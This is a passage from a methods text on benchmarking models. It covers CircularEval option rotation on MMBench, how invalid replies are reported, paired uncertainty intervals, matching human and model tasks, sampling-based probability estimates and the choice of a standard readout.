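An evaluator who lists the options in the prompt needs to test more than one order. MMBench does this with CircularEval. It asks a four-option question four times and moves every option along by one place each time. The model gets credit only if it is right all four times. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | One order | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
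| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |

OpenFlamingo's score of 36.7% overstated its ability, because it got almost none of those questions right under every rotation of the answer options. When a model must be right under every rotation, one that always picks the same letter scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets a four-option question right only 0.4% of the time. This rule also moved InternLM-XComposer2 ahead of GPT-4V.

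The rule is strict, however. A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly in each of the four orders would get credit for only 81% of the questions if the results were independent. A single refusal also makes the whole question count as wrong. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of cases, mostly when asked to identify celebrities. Liu and colleagues calculated that its score on their separate test set would rise from 74.3% to at most 76.2% if it had correctly answered every question it refused.

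Average accuracy over the four orders instead measures how often the model is right when the order is arbitrary. Reporting both figures lets readers distinguish inaccuracy from inconsistency.

### Reporting failures and uncertainty

An accuracy figure may not show how researchers counted invalid replies. In the MORABLES results, Mixtral 8x22B scored 56.9%, with the 8.0% of its replies that were invalid counted as wrong. Excluding those replies would have raised its accuracy to 61.8%. Even if all of them had been right, it would have scored only 64.9%, still well below Llama 3.3 70B. When researchers publish the number of invalid replies, readers can make this calculation and see whether the ranking depends on how those replies are scored.

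Alongside the accuracies, a comparison should report how many answers go from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, after switching methods, because opposite changes can cancel. It should also give an uncertainty interval for each difference in accuracy, calculated from the paired results on the same questions rather than from two separate totals.

If the aim is to compare models, the evaluator should also report whether the gap between them changes with the readout. Let *a* and *b* be the accuracies of models A and B, with a number for each readout:

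$$D=(a_1-b_1)-(a_2-b_2)$$

If *D* is zero, the choice of readout does not change the gap, even if it raises or lowers both scores. On MMBench, GPT-4V's lead over Gemini was 2.5 points when GPT-4 helped extract the answers and −0.3 when it did not, so *D* was 2.8 points. To put an interval around *D*, the evaluator can repeatedly draw questions at random, with replacement, and recalculate *D* each time. All four scores for a question have to stay together in each draw.

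### Giving people and models the same task

Comparing models with people requires the same care as comparing models with each other. The dispute over grammar tests arose largely because people had to judge a single sentence, while the researchers compared a model's probabilities for two sentences.

When Marcuzzo and colleagues had people check the fables, each person could mark several morals if they seemed equally good, but the models had to choose exactly one. Allowing people several answers made sense for finding ambiguous questions, which was the purpose of the check, but it means the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. To test human-likeness, the researchers would have to make people choose one moral or let the models choose several.

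The evaluator should also match the human task in the number of pictures shown together, the instructions and any practice items. If people saw the options in random order, the evaluator should average the model's results over different orders. Where no readout matches the human task exactly, it helps to choose the closest one before seeing the results and report at least one alternative.

### Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling

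For a closed model, an evaluator can estimate answer probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, the standard error of the estimate from *N* independent runs is:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *N* = 100, this is 0.03, which means that a 95% interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96.

| Runs per question | Standard error, *p* = 0.9 | Standard error, *p* = 0.5 |
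|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Ten times as many runs reduce the error only by a factor of about three. How many runs the evaluator needs depends on the purpose. If a test has 500 questions and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each, ten runs per question are enough to reduce the random variation in its average accuracy to 0.4 percentage points. But 100 runs might barely be enough to compare the spread of the model's answers on each question with the spread of people's answers. Tools can automate the repetition. For example, lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* includes a setting for the number of runs, which is one by default.

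The sampling settings also have to be right. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, with no other restriction, the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities. At 0, it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so 100 runs give no more information than one. At 0.5, probabilities of 70% and 30% for a one-token choice would become 84% and 16%. Some services don't let users change the temperature, so an evaluator can measure how the service behaves but can't recover the model's underlying probabilities.

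Sampling works badly for rare answers. If "No" never appears in 100 runs, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly too low. The evaluator can conclude only that the probability of "No" is probably below about 3%.

This makes it hard to choose between pictures. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with a probability of 99.9% for one picture and 99.99% for another. The margins differ by 2.3 logits, which a next-token readout would show immediately. With 100 runs per picture, the most likely result is "Yes" every time for both. It would take about 10,000 runs per picture to see "No" ten times for the first and once for the second.

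Estimating the log-likelihood of a full caption by sampling is practically impossible, because a caption with a log probability of −20 would appear about once in 500 million runs. Sampling also can't rank two options that the model never outputs, and it doesn't give access to hidden states.

### Whether everyone should use one readout

Requiring all evaluations to read answers the same way would make results from different laboratories easier to compare. It would also prevent evaluators from trying several methods and reporting the most flattering result, and it would save the compute needed to run them all. The obvious choice is a written answer with a fixed prompt and parser, because it works for open and closed models and is close to how people use them. These are good reasons to require a single method on a public leaderboard meant to help users choose a model.

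The arguments against a fixed readout are stronger in research on what models know. It favours models whose training suits it, which would put many base models at a disadvantage, and developers can train for the format without improving anything else. It can also hide faults in an evaluation. An evaluator who only sees a model fail with written letters may accept the result, but would have a reason to inspect the prompt if the model succeeded when scored another way.

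A leaderboard could require the same written-answer test for every model and let researchers add other readouts beside it. It could also publish the models' replies, as VLMEvalKit's developers do for their leaderboard, so that others can apply a different parser without rerunning the models. For open models, it could save the probabilities of the answer letters too, which would take very little space and let readers check the margins between them.
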